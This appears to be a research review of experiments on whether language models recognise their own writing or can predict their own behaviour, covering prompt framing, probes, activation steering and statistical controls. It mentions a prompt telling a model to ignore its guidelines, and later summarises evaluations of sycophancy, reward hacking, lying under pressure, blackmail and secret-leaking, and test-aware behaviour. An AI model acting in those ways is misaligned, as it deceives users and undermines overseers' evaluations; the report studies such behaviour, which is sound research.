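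Other experiments did vary the prompt, in tests where researchers insert a concept into a model's internal activity and ask whether it notices anything. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tried seven prompts on Qwen3-235B and Gemma3-27B. In the original prompt, the researchers told the model that insertions happened on half the trials. In another, they offered it the chance to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, and in a third they put the rate at only 20% and asked for caution. With all three, both models detected some insertions and never reported one that had not happened. A prompt with no explanation, just the question "Notice anything unusual?", produced fewer correct detections and more false alarms, as did one with hints about what an insertion might feel like.

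Requiring answers in a "Detection: Yes/No" format suppressed detection in Gemma but not in Qwen. If a researcher had compared two framings in that format, it could have lowered Gemma's scores on both and hidden a difference between them.

The same paper varied the form of the dialogue for Gemma. Reversing the roles, removing the role labels or leaving out the usual chat formatting lowered the detection rate without producing false alarms. When the question appeared in a story, or in a dialogue between characters called Alice and Bob, the model began to report insertions that had not happened. If the researchers had counted only correct detections, they might have mistaken some of the model's made-up reports for real detections.

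Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested each of four descriptions of the insertion under six background conditions. An explanation of how detection might work had sharply raised the rate of correct reports in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. To find out why it helped, they also tried meaningless filler of the same length, a poetic text, a cheerful text about gardening, and a history of introspection in human psychology. Each score below is the average of the accuracy on trials with an insertion and the accuracy on trials without one, so guessing gives 50%.

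| How the prompt described the insertion | No document | Explanation of detection | Best other document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly, as a change to the model's activity | 50% | 70% | 57% |
| Vaguely, as a concept that may seem "particularly salient" | 68% | within 72–84% | 84% (filler) |

With the accurate description, the explanation helped far more than filler did, so its content seems to have mattered. With the vague description, every document helped, and filler helped most. The same control would therefore have supported opposite conclusions depending on which description the researchers paired it with. A prompt that wrongly said the researchers had fine-tuned the model's weights worked about as well as the accurate one, so understanding the mechanism can't fully account for the improvement.

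The effect also varied between models. Qwen2.5-72B scored 88.6% with the accurate description and the explanation. Adding the explanation lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, well below chance. A framing that brings out an ability in one model can mislead another, so researchers need to repeat the comparison for each model they want to make claims about.

### A gap that looked like self-knowledge

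Even a carefully chosen control can change more than its designers intended. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) ran into this problem in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* and explain why they lost confidence in their first interpretation.

The researchers injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B at various layers. In the first-person condition, the researcher explained the experiment, the model replied "Ok", and the researcher asked whether it detected an injected thought. In the third-person condition, the model read a transcript of the same exchange between a researcher and another AI model, and had to say whether the other model had received an injection. The researchers still injected the concept into the answering model. It had no evidence about the other model, so a "yes" could only be an error.

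At many layers, the models answered "yes" about the other model as often as about themselves. This suggests that the insertion made them more likely to answer "yes" to this kind of question, whichever model it was about. But at some early layers, they answered "yes" much more often about themselves. In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald took this gap as evidence of direct access, meaning that the model answers from its own state instead of inferring the answer from other evidence.

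But the third-person prompt was also much longer than the first-person prompt, and it presented the exchange as a transcript. The researchers therefore wrote long first-person prompts, in which Qwen read the transcript as a conversation with "yourself". One version asked whether a thought had been injected into "you", another asked what the model believed, and a third told it to answer "based on your current internals". All three produced low rates of "yes" at the early layers, close to those in the third-person condition. Changing the subject back to "you" had not restored the gap, and Lederman and Mahowald concluded that the length of the prompt had caused it.

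They then tried a short third-person prompt. In it, they addressed the model as "you, Qwen" and asked it to detect thoughts injected into a second participant, "Chat", whose "Ok" appeared under a separate, non-standard role. Qwen answered "yes" about Chat far more often than with the long prompt, though often still less than about itself.

| | Short exchange | Long prompt with a transcript |
|---|---|---|
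| Question about the model itself | High at early layers | Low |
| Question about another model | Much higher than with the long prompt, often still below the rate for itself | Low |

The original experiment filled only two diagonally opposite cells of this table, so it could not separate any effect of the subject from the effect of the prompt's form. The remaining gap between the short prompts gives some support to direct access. The researchers did not reverse that conclusion, but they became less confident in it because the role was unfamiliar and the results were sensitive to small changes.

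The follow-up cannot separate the effect of length from that of transcript format, because the long first-person prompts were both longer and written as transcripts. Placing filler text before the live exchange, like the filler that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used, would show whether length alone was responsible. In authorship tests, the five questions should be about equally long, and no single question should come with an added explanation. If "Which would you write?" comes with a paragraph about imagining oneself in the situation, "Which would a capable AI assistant write?" needs a matching paragraph.

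### Framings that supply the answer

A framing can also raise a score by leading the model to the answer. Lederman and Mahowald found some of this effect when they kept the experimental setup but asked about things that could not be true. They told Qwen that on half the trials they would give it the sensation of having hands, and then inserted an unrelated concept. At one layer and strength, it answered that it felt hands 29% of the time. Asked in the same style whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind, it answered "yes" 16.3% of the time, although it always answered "no" without an insertion. Rates were higher for genuine detection questions at the same layer, so these errors could account for part, but not all, of the apparent detection.

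In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) examined how a question's assumptions affect claims about consciousness. Šekrst asked an OLMo 2 model with about a billion parameters ten questions about inner life and sampled 25 answers to each. Asked plainly, the model denied having an inner life 58.8% of the time. When it was first told in the prompt that it was a system with no inner life, the denial rate rose to 92.0%. In a separate set of prompts, the model denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers to "Are you conscious?", but in 19 of 25 answers it said it was conscious when told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly.

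When the prompt reported that a researcher believed the model had experiences, the model disagreed in 22 of 25 answers and never agreed. Training had given it a strong habit of denial, which a direct instruction overcame but a reported opinion did not. The denials also depended on formatting. Without the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak, the model that had been told it had no inner life denied having one only 48.8% of the time. These results come from one very small model, on a question whose true answer nobody can check, so they don't show how often a current model would accept a false claim about authorship.

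A rise in "yes" answers is not enough to show that a new framing improves self-recognition. Suppose a researcher replaces "Did you write this?" with "Our logs show that you wrote this. Do you recognise it?", and the share of its own texts that a model claims jumps from 5% to 95%. If the model also claims 93% of other authors' texts, its d′ is only about 0.17. The new question has made the model more likely to say "yes", but its answers barely distinguish its own texts from anyone else's.

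A forced choice between two texts prevents this mistake, because the model can't claim both. But the question can still give away the answer, as in "You usually open with the place. Which of these would you write?" Any model could do well on that by picking the text that opens with the place. Researchers can check for this by replacing the model's own text in each pair with one by a sibling model and asking the same question. If the model picks the sibling's text over the other text as often as it picked its own, the framing has directed it to a feature that its own text and the sibling's share.

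Šekrst proposes the stricter rule that a report about a system's inner states should count as evidence only if it stays stable when the question is reframed, including when the new wording assumes the opposite answer. Under that rule, if a model recognised its text under one wording of "Did you write this?" and denied it under another, neither answer would count as evidence. This seems too strict for authorship, because a researcher has a record of who wrote each text and can check the answers against it. If one wording reliably separates the model's texts from closely matched texts by others, the answers must draw on some information about authorship, even if another wording fails. The rule makes more sense for someone who has no such record and has to rely on what the model says, since they can't tell which of its conflicting answers to believe.

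## Looking for self-knowledge that the answers do not show

Comparing framings can reveal self-knowledge only if at least one question elicits it. When every question fails, a researcher can examine the model's internal activity while it processes a text, measure how well it predicts its own text, or train it to recognise its own text and see how much it improves. Each method can find relevant information in a model that always answers "no", but each can also give a strong result for a model that has no self-knowledge it could use. A strong result therefore needs controls that rule out other explanations.

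*Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* reports experiments on Llama 3 8B that cover the model's answers, internal activity and predictions. Christopher Ackerman and Nina Panickssery (not the Panickssery who tested GPT-4 on summaries) compared the chat model's text with human text in four collections: two of news summaries, one of answers based on Wikipedia articles, and one of continuations of existing texts. After they trimmed all the texts to the same length, the chat model could still pick its own text over a human's in every collection. But it could barely tell its text from other AI models' text, if at all, except for the base model's, which was sometimes garbled.

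They also showed each model one text at a time, and counted the model as right if it gave "yes" a higher probability for its own text than for the matching human one. The chat model scored 57% and 61% on the news summaries, 66% on the continuations, and 52% on the Wikipedia answers, the last no better than chance. The base model scored about 50% on all of these. This fits the paper's explanation that only the chat model had been exposed to its own text. But a base model is also worse at answering questions, so its score alone doesn't show that it lacked the information.

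### What a probe can find

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) had four small models summarise BBC news articles in a sentence or two, then trained a linear probe to separate each model's summaries from the human ones. On new articles, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B reached an area under the ROC curve of over 99%, even when the model read the summary without the article. Llama 3 8B's yes-or-no answers scored 61% on BBC summaries, so the probe seems to have found far more than the answers show.

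However, the probe had an advantage over the model because it had learned from summaries of about 6,500 articles, with each summary labelled as the model's or a person's. The probe's success shows that the two kinds of summary produce different activations, and almost any consistent difference in wording would do that. The probes also worked about equally well at every layer after the first, which suggests that fairly simple features of the wording were enough.

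As with the "who" task, using another AI model's text instead of the human summaries would make this a better test of self-knowledge. Researchers can also apply the cross-prediction control to activations by training the same kind of probe on a second model's activations while that model reads the same texts. If Qwen's activations separate Llama's summaries from the human ones as well as Llama's do, the result doesn't depend on Llama's self-knowledge.

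Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Surgery*, used a probe to change what models answer. They tested small Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models on answers to questions about subjects such as medicine and law. When the models saw one text at a time, their average accuracy was 39%, 49% and 49%. Zhou and colleagues then did the following for each model:

1. They recorded its final-layer activations for texts it had written and for texts by another author.
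2. For each group, they found the 64 directions that best captured its activations.
3. For a new text, they checked which group's directions captured more of the activation, and took that group as the author.
4. They pushed the activation strongly towards the output word that expressed this verdict.

Average accuracy rose to 83%, 66% and 88%. Zhou and colleagues describe this as awakening an "implicit territorial awareness". They think the models fail to express this awareness because information is lost between the final layer and the choice of a word.

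I don't think the experiment supports that interpretation. The classifier labels the text's author in step 3, and step 4 only makes the model print that label. The same procedure could make a model report which of two strangers wrote a letter, even if the model had no information about either of them.

It is also doubtful that the information was lost. The output layer turns a few thousand numbers into scores for more than 100,000 possible tokens, which would normally preserve nearly everything. More likely, the scores for "yes" and "no" depend very little on the part of the activation that separates the authors. A model that had lost the information should also score about 50% by guessing, but Qwen scored 39%. It may have tended to reverse the two answers, or given some unusable answers that counted as errors.

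A probe's success does not show that the model uses the information. To find out, researchers have to change the part of the activation that the probe reads and see whether the model's own answer changes, without telling the model which answer to give.

### Changing the activity and watching the answer

Ackerman and Panickssery ran an experiment of this kind on the Llama 3 chat model. They took 290 pairs in which the model had correctly labelled both its own text and the human one, and subtracted the average activation for the human texts from the average for its own. The result was a direction in the model's activations. They then removed the parts of this direction that only reflected saying "A", "yes" or "I".

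Adding this direction around the middle layers made the model claim to have written essentially every text, and subtracting it made the model deny writing essentially all of them. For example, the unaltered model attributed a news paragraph about election lawsuits to a journalist, but with the direction added, it answered "I think that I wrote this!" The same change had little effect on an unrelated question about a person's name, so it wasn't just making the model more agreeable.

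Adding a direction can push a model into a state it would never reach by itself, so adding it shows only that the direction can control the answer. Removing the direction is a better test of whether the model normally relies on it. Removal cut the share of texts that the chat model claimed as its own from about 50% to under 30%, and made no difference to the base model.

But with the direction removed, the chat model claimed fewer texts as its own, whoever had written them. A stricter threshold for saying "yes" would have the same effect, even if the model could tell the texts apart as well as before. A drop in d′ after removal would show that the direction carries information about authorship. The experimenters came closest to testing this when they removed the direction only from the text that the model was judging. The probability of the correct answer then fell in 53–58% of trials, where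 50% would mean no effect, and one of the four results was not statistically significant. The direction probably carries a little information about authorship.

The direction also may not be specific to this model. The texts that activated it most were cheerful and conversational, while those that activated it least were rude or technical. AI assistants generally write in a friendly tone, so the direction could represent "sounds like an assistant". A researcher could check this by measuring how strongly texts by other chat models activate it.

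The base model is a clear example of information that a researcher can decode but the model doesn't use. Its activity along the direction was also higher for model-written texts than for human-written ones, but was unrelated to its answers. In the chat model, the activity and the answers correlated, but only at a little over 0.1.

### The source that a conversation assigns

Hidden tags in a conversation show whether each message comes from the assistant, the user or the system (the operator's instructions). In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026; not the group behind AwarenessBench) tested whether models keep track of these tags. They placed the same short, neutral text under each tag, so that only the tag differed, and then asked, "Who wrote the message before this question?"

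The models had not generated any of the 150 texts. If a text had the assistant's tag, the correct answer was "you", even though the researchers had supplied the text. The experiment therefore tests whether a model registers the source that the conversation assigns to a text, and can't show whether the model recognises its own writing.

Li and colleagues first looked for an internal mark that sets the assistant's messages apart. For each text, they calculated

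R = distance(user, system) / average distance of the assistant version from the other two

where the distances are between the activations for the same text under different tags. A small R means that the assistant version stands apart. They calculated the same ratio for the user and the system, and counted a layer as carrying the mark if the assistant's ratio was the smallest for at least 80% of the test texts. A model had the mark if any layer beyond the first third carried it.

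They counted a model as recognising its messages if it answered "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for the assistant's messages than for anyone else's. The 25 models, from 14 developers, divided as follows:

| | Recognises the assistant's messages as its own | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Has the internal mark | 7 | 6 |
| Lacks the mark | 0 | 12 |

If the mark and the answers were unrelated, all seven successful models would fall among the 13 with the mark only 0.4% of the time. That figure overstates the evidence somewhat, because models from the same developer often resemble each other. The standard for recognition was also lenient. Qwen3.8-27B answered "you" for 77% of the assistant's messages and at most 7% of the others. But EXAONE 4.0.1 32B also counts as a success, and in a later test it answered "you" for only 24% of the assistant's messages, against 5% of the user's.

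The edits are stronger evidence that the mark matters. In six of the successful models, the researchers found the eight directions in each layer along which the assistant and user versions of a text differed most. They then replaced the assistant version's values along those directions with the user version's, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. After this edit, the models output "you" at most 7% of the time.

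The reverse edit made the models claim some of the user's messages, but the effect varied a lot. It closed only 9% of the gap between the two kinds of message in GLM-5.3-Flash, but between half and all of it in three of the other models. As a control, Li and colleagues made the same edits along eight random directions, which changed the rate of "you" by at most 15 points. The edited models still answered at least 93% of questions about the text's content and about multiplication correctly, so the edits had not simply damaged them.

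The researchers used a guessing game to test whether the models used the mark when nobody asked who had written anything. In one message, the writer announces that they set the secret number. If that message has the assistant's tag, the model should wait for a guess, and if it has the user's tag, the model should make one. When the researchers removed the mark from the assistant's message, gpt-oss-120b went from always acting as the setter to never doing so. Random edits had almost no effect. When Qwen3.8-27B played without written reasoning, removing the mark did not change how it played, although it had stopped the model from saying "you", so the model must have had another way to work out its role.

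The six models that have the mark but don't say "you" are good candidates for an elicitation failure. Nobody has yet shown that they use the mark for much, because the researchers made their edits only in models that already answered well. The game could help show whether they do. A model that never says "you" but takes the right role in the game would be using the information that its answers don't show.

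Framing affects a model's activations as well as its answers, because both depend on the prompt. Qwen3.8-27B's standard format adds an empty reasoning block to the assistant's messages. When Li and colleagues left it out, the share of the model's answers without reasoning that were "you" fell from 79% to 10%, and the mark survived in only nine of 64 layers. Gemma 4 31B failed when the message opened the conversation but succeeded when the message followed a user's request, and its mark appeared only in the second case. Anyone who reports that a model lacks internal information should therefore say which prompts they tried.

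### How well the model predicts its own text

Researchers can also measure whether a model finds its own text more predictable than other people's. The usual measure is perplexity, which is lower when the model gave the words of a text higher probabilities. Ackerman and Panickssery calculated it for the chat model's texts and the matching human ones:

| Texts | Pairs in which its own text was more predictable | Pairs in which "yes" was more probable for its own text |
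|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail summaries | 80% | 57% |
| BBC summaries | 54% | 61% |
| Answers based on Wikipedia | 64% | 52% |
| Continuations | 99% | 66% |

In three of the four collections, always picking the more predictable text would have scored better than the model's answers. Yet the model doesn't seem to have used predictability. When it chose between two texts, the correlation between its choices and the texts' perplexity was never above 0.16, and it was close to zero when the alternative was human text.

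Predictability alone is a poor measure of authorship. Famous texts are also highly predictable, because the model saw them many times in training. Predictability also depends heavily on what comes before the text. Ardoin and colleagues found that perplexity separated Llama 3.1 8B's summaries from human ones almost perfectly when the prompt came first, with an area under the ROC curve of 99%. Without the prompt, the area fell to 48%, which is about chance. For Ministral 3 8B without the prompt, it was 32%, so the human summaries were usually more predictable to the model than its own.

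*From Simulation to Enaction* addresses part of this problem by having every model read every other model's text. Five chat models answered the same 20 prompts, and the experimenters measured each model's entropy, or uncertainty about the next word, as it read all the answers. Every model was least uncertain when reading its own answers. If Llama's answers had just been easy to predict, all five models should have been least uncertain when reading Llama's. The advantage for a model's own answers was missing in models with about two billion parameters and clearest in those with about 70 billion.

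The experimenters also looked for the cause inside Llama 3.1 70B. They could easily decode the model's uncertainty from its activations, but pushing the activations along the directions used for decoding barely changed how uncertain it was. Pushing along directions that tracked how surprising the latest word had been did have an effect. So some of the information they decoded described the model's behaviour well but played little part in producing it.

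The same paper tested whether a model can use its lower uncertainty to answer a question about itself. The experimenters used prefills, in which a researcher writes the first few words of the model's reply. A typical prompt was "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and the prefill was "Haggis is". Llama had to complete the reply and then say whether someone had prefilled the beginning. In the five subject areas where the experimenters examined this closely, it gave "prefilled" a probability of 56% to 99%.

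The experimenters then replaced the model's stored representation of the request with one from "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". The probability of "prefilled" fell below 1% in four areas and to 16% in the fifth. The opposite swap made the model report prefills that had not happened. Both swaps worked even after the model had finished its reply, so the model seems to check the reply against the request only when it has to judge whether the reply was prefilled.

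Next, they split the effect of the swap into two parts. The part along the directions for uncertainty and surprise didn't change the verdict, and the rest reproduced the full effect. Llama therefore has at least two ways of responding to text that isn't its own, and its explicit reports don't seem to use the one that lowers its uncertainty. If the same is true of anonymous texts, a model could be consistently less uncertain about its own writing and still be unable to use that difference when asked "Did you write this?"

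The swap may have worked partly because the new request mentions haggis, so any reader could see whether the reply fitted it. That wouldn't explain why Llama initially showed suspicion, since haggis is a good answer to "Think of a food". Perhaps Llama had been about to name a different food, or perhaps haggis is just an odd choice. Asking a second model to judge the same transcripts would help distinguish these explanations.

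### What a high claim rate leaves open

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026), a companion to the entropy study, asked the same Llama model whether it had written anonymous one-sentence news summaries. On about 30 summaries per condition, the model gave an average probability of 85–88% that it had written the ones that were its own. The average was near zero for human summaries and for famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence. The model finds famous texts very easy to predict, so it can't have been claiming authorship of whatever seemed predictable.

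These results look much better than Llama 3 8B's. However, the model was about as confident that it had written its base model's summaries, and other "off-policy" summaries that it had not produced in the normal way, as it was about its own. G. suggests that the model recognises these as summaries it could have written. If the experiment had compared the model's summaries only with human text, the model would have seemed to know exactly which summaries were its own.

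G. also looked for what drives the claims by pushing the model's activations along a direction linked to uncertainty. On 20 of the model's own summaries and 20 human ones, strong pushes made it claim nearly all of them or almost none, whoever had written them. As with the Llama 3 8B direction, this mostly shows that the researcher can move the threshold for saying "yes". When G. pushed only the activations on the summary's words, the model stopped claiming its own summaries whether the push was towards more or less uncertainty. Because opposite pushes had the same effect, this looks more like damage than control. No single direction that G. measured correlated with the model's answers above about 0.6.

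G. had Llama write summaries as 22 characters, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon, and then asked the default assistant whether it had written them. The more uncertain the assistant was about a text, compared with the character that wrote it, the less likely it was to claim it (a correlation of −0.81). The equivalent comparison no longer predicted the model's answers when it judged authorship while playing a distinctive character such as the pirate. Researchers who find an internal signal that matches a model's answers under one persona should therefore test it again before relying on it under another.

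### Training the model on the task

Models that fail to recognize their own text when asked directly can often be trained to do so, as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were with their own summaries. But the training may teach a model that a certain style is its own, when the test was meant to find out whether it already knew this.

Training can create even the subtler signals. *From Simulation to Enaction* compared versions of OLMo 3 32B saved at successive stages of training. The base model was no less uncertain about its own text than about other models'. After supervised fine-tuning on example replies, it was less uncertain about its own text, but only when that text had the assistant's tag. Further training on which of two replies people prefer extended this difference to text with the user's tag or no tag, and reinforcement learning widened it. None of this training was specifically about recognising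 authors, so a researcher who adds training on that task can hardly assume that it leaves the model's self-knowledge unchanged.

The cross-prediction control also helps here. If a second model learns to identify the first model's text equally well from the same examples, the examples contained enough information for the task.

It would also help to teach the same model a false identity. Suppose that after training on 200 examples, a model correctly identifies its own text 85% of the time. The researcher then trains a fresh copy on equally many examples to answer "yes" to a sibling model's text. If that copy reaches 84%, the training has probably just taught each copy to connect a style with an answer. If it reaches only 60%, the original model may have been partly able to recognize its own style before training.

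The model's own style might also just be easier to learn than the sibling's. To check, the researcher can train an unrelated model on both tasks. If the unrelated model also scores 85% on the first model's text and 60% on the sibling's, the first model's advantage had nothing to do with self-knowledge. But if it learns both styles equally well, the first model's advantage is specific to its own text.

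The number of examples a model needs also roughly indicates how much the training added. A model that succeeds after ten examples probably needed little more than an explanation of the task, while one that needs 10,000 may have gained most of its self-knowledge from them. Fine-tuning also changes how a model writes, so researchers should collect new texts from the trained version before testing whether it recognises its own writing.

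## Deciding when failure is evidence of absence

Sometimes a model fails every test because it really doesn't know its own writing. A researcher has good grounds for that conclusion when five conditions hold:

1. There is something to know, because the model's texts differ from the others in ways that someone could learn.
2. The model passes a positive control, which is a task in the same format that it should pass if it understands the question and is able to answer.
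3. Several framings fail, and they differ enough that no single obstacle is likely to block them all.
4. The sample is large enough to rule out any effect that would matter.
5. The researcher closed the list of framings before seeing the results.

It makes sense to check that something distinguishes the texts and that the model can handle the format before checking whether there are enough answers, because even thousands of answers are of little use if either condition fails.

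### Is there anything to recognise?

To find out whether models' texts differ, researchers can train a classifier to tell them apart. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained one on 10,000 replies from each of five chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It named the right model for 97.1% of new replies, compared with 20% for guessing. With only two models to choose from, it was right at least 97% of the time. Simple differences in length and layout don't explain this. For four smaller models, accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 93.0% when the researchers limited replies to 100 words, and to 91.4% when they asked for plain text.

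Closely related models are much harder to separate. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5, the classifier was right 59.8% of the time (guessing gives 25%), and it distinguished the 14-billion-parameter version from the 32-billion one only 63.1% of the time. If the 14-billion version had to pick its own text from pairs containing one text from each of these two models, and recognized its style as well as the classifier did, it would be right about 68% of the time under the equal-variance assumption from signal detection theory. A score of 60% would then achieve more than half of the possible improvement over guessing, although the same score would look poor in a test against Claude.

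Some tests rely on differences that are almost undetectable in the text. Sun and colleagues could barely distinguish replies that one Llama model had written under different sampling methods, reaching at best 59.6% accuracy in a two-way choice. A model's failure to tell which sampling method produced its text therefore shows very little about its self-knowledge.

The classifier should learn from the same kind of text as the recognition test uses, since a one-sentence news summary contains fewer clues about its source than a full chat reply. It also needs to be accurate. Sun and colleagues' classifiers ranged from 66.0% to 87.3% accuracy on text from base models, depending on the network they started from. A successful classifier meets only the first condition, because it learned from thousands of labelled examples that the model may never have had.

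### A task that the model should pass

The best positive control uses the same texts and answer format as the recognition test, but gives the model the knowledge it may lack. For example, the researcher could tell the model that the summary it wrote mentions the mayor, then ask which of the two summaries it wrote. A model that still answers at random has not understood the task or can't answer in that format, so its failure on the real test is not evidence that it lacks self-knowledge. Passing is weaker evidence against reluctance, because a model may claim a text when given a reason to but refuse when it has to rely on its own impression.

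Another kind of control checks whether the test can detect the ability in a model that has it. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the internal activity of eight open models and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers did not distinguish altered runs from untouched ones. Ferrara then trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B on 800 examples to report such alterations. It correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 untouched ones, even though the alterations were new to it, so the prompts and scoring evidently work. But the training may also have taught the model what the question meant, so the control doesn't show that the original models understood it.

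### Framings that fail for different reasons

In the invented example from the start of the report, one failed test lowered the probability of self-knowledge only from 50% to 39%, because each of the four steps other than having the information went right just 80% of the time. Three such independent failures would lower it to 20%, and five would lower it to below 10%. If a positive control shows that each of those steps goes right 95% of the time, a single failure lowers the probability to 16%, which is further than three failures would at 80%.

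Different framings are rarely independent. Five rewordings of "Did you write this?" could all fail because of the same tendency to avoid claiming authorship, so it is better to choose each framing to remove a particular obstacle. A forced choice removes the option of claiming no text at all, and a self-prediction question avoids the need for a claim about the past. A few worked examples in the prompt can clarify the task, and room for written reasoning helps a model that has the relevant information but can't combine it in one step.

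### How many trials are enough

Suppose a model picks its own text 51% of the time in 400 trials. The 95% margin of error is about 5 points, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 56%. With 50 trials, the margin is about 14 points, so the same score is compatible with an accuracy of 65%, which would be a real ability. Neither result differs significantly from chance, but only the larger study rules out an ability that strong.

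Equivalence testing is a way to show that an effect is too small to matter, instead of merely failing to find one. The usual version, called two one-sided tests, works like this:

1. Before collecting data, choose the largest effect that would be unimportant, for example 5 points either side of 50%.
2. Test whether the true score is below 55%.
3. Test whether it is above 45%.
4. Conclude that the score is equivalent to guessing only if both tests succeed.

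Running each test at the 5% level is equivalent to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between 45% and 55%. For 51% correct in 400 trials, the interval runs from 46.9% to 55.1%, so the study narrowly fails to establish equivalence. The table shows the smallest margin that a score of about 51% would support.

| Trials | 95% margin of error | Smallest equivalence margin supported |
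|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±13.9 points | ±12.6 points |
| 400 | ±4.9 points | ±5.1 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±3.6 points |
| 2,500 | ±2.0 points | ±2.6 points |

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a study of a sycophancy benchmark, tested whether position, a suspected confound, affected Qwen3-4B. Free-form answers to 196 items gave evidence of absence. The effect was equivalent to zero within 4.5 points, and the Bayes factor was 11.9, meaning that the data were about 12 times as probable if there was no effect as under the alternative. The multiple-choice test used fewer items and its bound was 15.2 points, so the paper calls that result "unresolved, not confirmed null".

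Ferrara reported the tightest equivalence margin that the data supported rather than fixing one in advance. Over 11,216 pairs of runs, the area under the ROC curve exceeded 50% by less than 0.15 points. However, a model that always gives the same answer scores exactly 50% with no variation, so it passes any equivalence test. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same yes-or-no answer on every run that could be scored, yet its stated confidence separated altered runs from untouched ones, with an area under the curve of 64.7%. An equivalence test on final answers can therefore pass because of response bias alone, so researchers should run it on probabilities or confidence ratings where they can.

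### Why the list of framings has to close

If a model fails under six well-chosen framings, a critic can always suggest another, and the suggestion may be reasonable. But the number of possible framings is unlimited, so no set of failures could refute the claim that one of them would bring the knowledge out. The fact that the claim hasn't been refuted is therefore no reason to believe it.

Fixing the list of framings in advance replaces that claim with one that can be proved false, that at least one framing on the list will work. To make the list fair, researchers could ask someone who expects the model to succeed to contribute framings before anyone collects data. If every framing on the list fails, researchers can conclude that the model can't use the knowledge under those conditions. A new framing that works with proper controls would overturn this conclusion, but the mere possibility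 of one would not.

An objection to treating failure as evidence of absence deserves more weight if it identifies an obstacle that none of the tests removed and predicts which new test should work. If a closed list of mirror tests for cleaner wrasse had contained only blue and green marks, a critic could have pointed out that a fish that eats parasites has little reason to care about a blue spot. That objection suggests testing with a mark that looks like a parasite. The objection that researchers might not have asked the right way deserves less weight because it doesn't identify an obstacle or suggest a new test.

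### Testing whether models know how they behave

*Strangers to Themselves* (September 2026) comes closer to meeting these conditions than most studies of self-knowledge, though it concerns how often models behave in certain ways, not whether they recognise their own texts. Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar compared questions about "you" with questions about AI in general, using nine evaluations that covered knowledge, demographic bias, sycophancy, reward hacking, lying under pressure and several kinds of misconduct by AI agents. They tested twelve models, counting three large ones twice because each ran with and without reasoning.

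Each evaluation has many conditions, and the researchers measured a rate for each condition. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, a condition is an exam subject, and the rate is how often the model gives up a correct answer when the user insists on another. The researchers compared fifteen methods of predicting those rates. A method scores well if its predictions rise and fall with the measured rates across conditions.

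| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself from a general description | +0.04 |
| The model, asked about itself and shown the exact test items | +0.24 |
| The model, asked about capable AI agents in general and shown the same items | +0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, averaged, with the same items | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | +0.53 |

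The +0.35 is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it looks. Averaging many models' answers removes much of the noise in any one of them, which gives the average an advantage over a single model's answer that is unrelated to self-knowledge. A fairer comparison takes one model's answers at a time and checks whose behaviour they fit. These answers correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models', so they show very little knowledge specific to the model.

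To find out how much there was to know, Blandfort and Pawar estimated what share of each behaviour was specific to a model:

specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's rates and the average of other models' rates, and c is the noise ceiling, the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach. The model-specific share was only about 4% for knowledge, because models find the same subjects hard, and about 97% for one of the agent evaluations. A model's failure to predict itself is therefore weak evidence of missing self-knowledge on the knowledge test and stronger evidence on the agent evaluation. These shares are upper limits on what a model could report about itself, since a behaviour can be peculiar to a model without the model being able to report it.

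Noise ceilings are necessary because the measured rates are uncertain. A model that gives way half the time could easily do so on 8 or 12 of 20 questions. The researchers simulated each set of measurements twice, correlated the two simulations, and took the square root of that correlation as the ceiling. A correlation of 0.64, for instance, gives a ceiling of 0.8. When the models could see the exact items, they typically reached 27% of the ceiling.

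They dropped 15 of the 108 combinations of model and evaluation, six because the rates were too noisy and nine because the model never showed the behaviour. Dropping them is reasonable for a test based on correlation, but it means the test can miss accurate self-predictions. For example, GPT-5.5 never chose the harmful action in the scenarios about blackmailing someone, leaking company secrets or letting a person die. If it had predicted that it never would, it would have been right but received no credit.

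### Were the models unable or unwilling?

The paper divides the path from the researcher's question to the final score into eight links, and lists which checks bear on each. The main ones are:

| What could have gone wrong | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The question didn't explain how the behaviour is measured | Add a full description of the measurement | No improvement |
| The model imagined different situations | Show it the exact items | Better, but no better than the generic question |
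| Its answers were erratic | Split repeated answers into two halves and compare them | Halves agreed closely (0.8–0.95) |
| It knew but wouldn't say | Deniable questions, slang, forced choices | No general improvement |
| The measured behaviour was noisy | Noise ceilings | Unreliable cases dropped |
| It behaved differently because it noticed the test | None | Open |

The deniable question comes from survey research, where it is called a list experiment. The researcher gives the model a list of behaviours and asks only how many of them it would do. Some lists include the sensitive behaviour and others leave it out. If the average answer is 2.6 with it and 2.1 without it, the implied rate of that behaviour is 50%, and the model never has to say which behaviours it would do. The researchers tried this on six models and four evaluations, with 100 runs for each prediction. The predictions' average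 correlation with behaviour was 0.00 (95% confidence interval −0.09 to +0.10). In a survey, however, the method protects one respondent among many. Here the answers came from repeated runs of a single model, so it's unclear whether the method gave the model any more reason to be candid.

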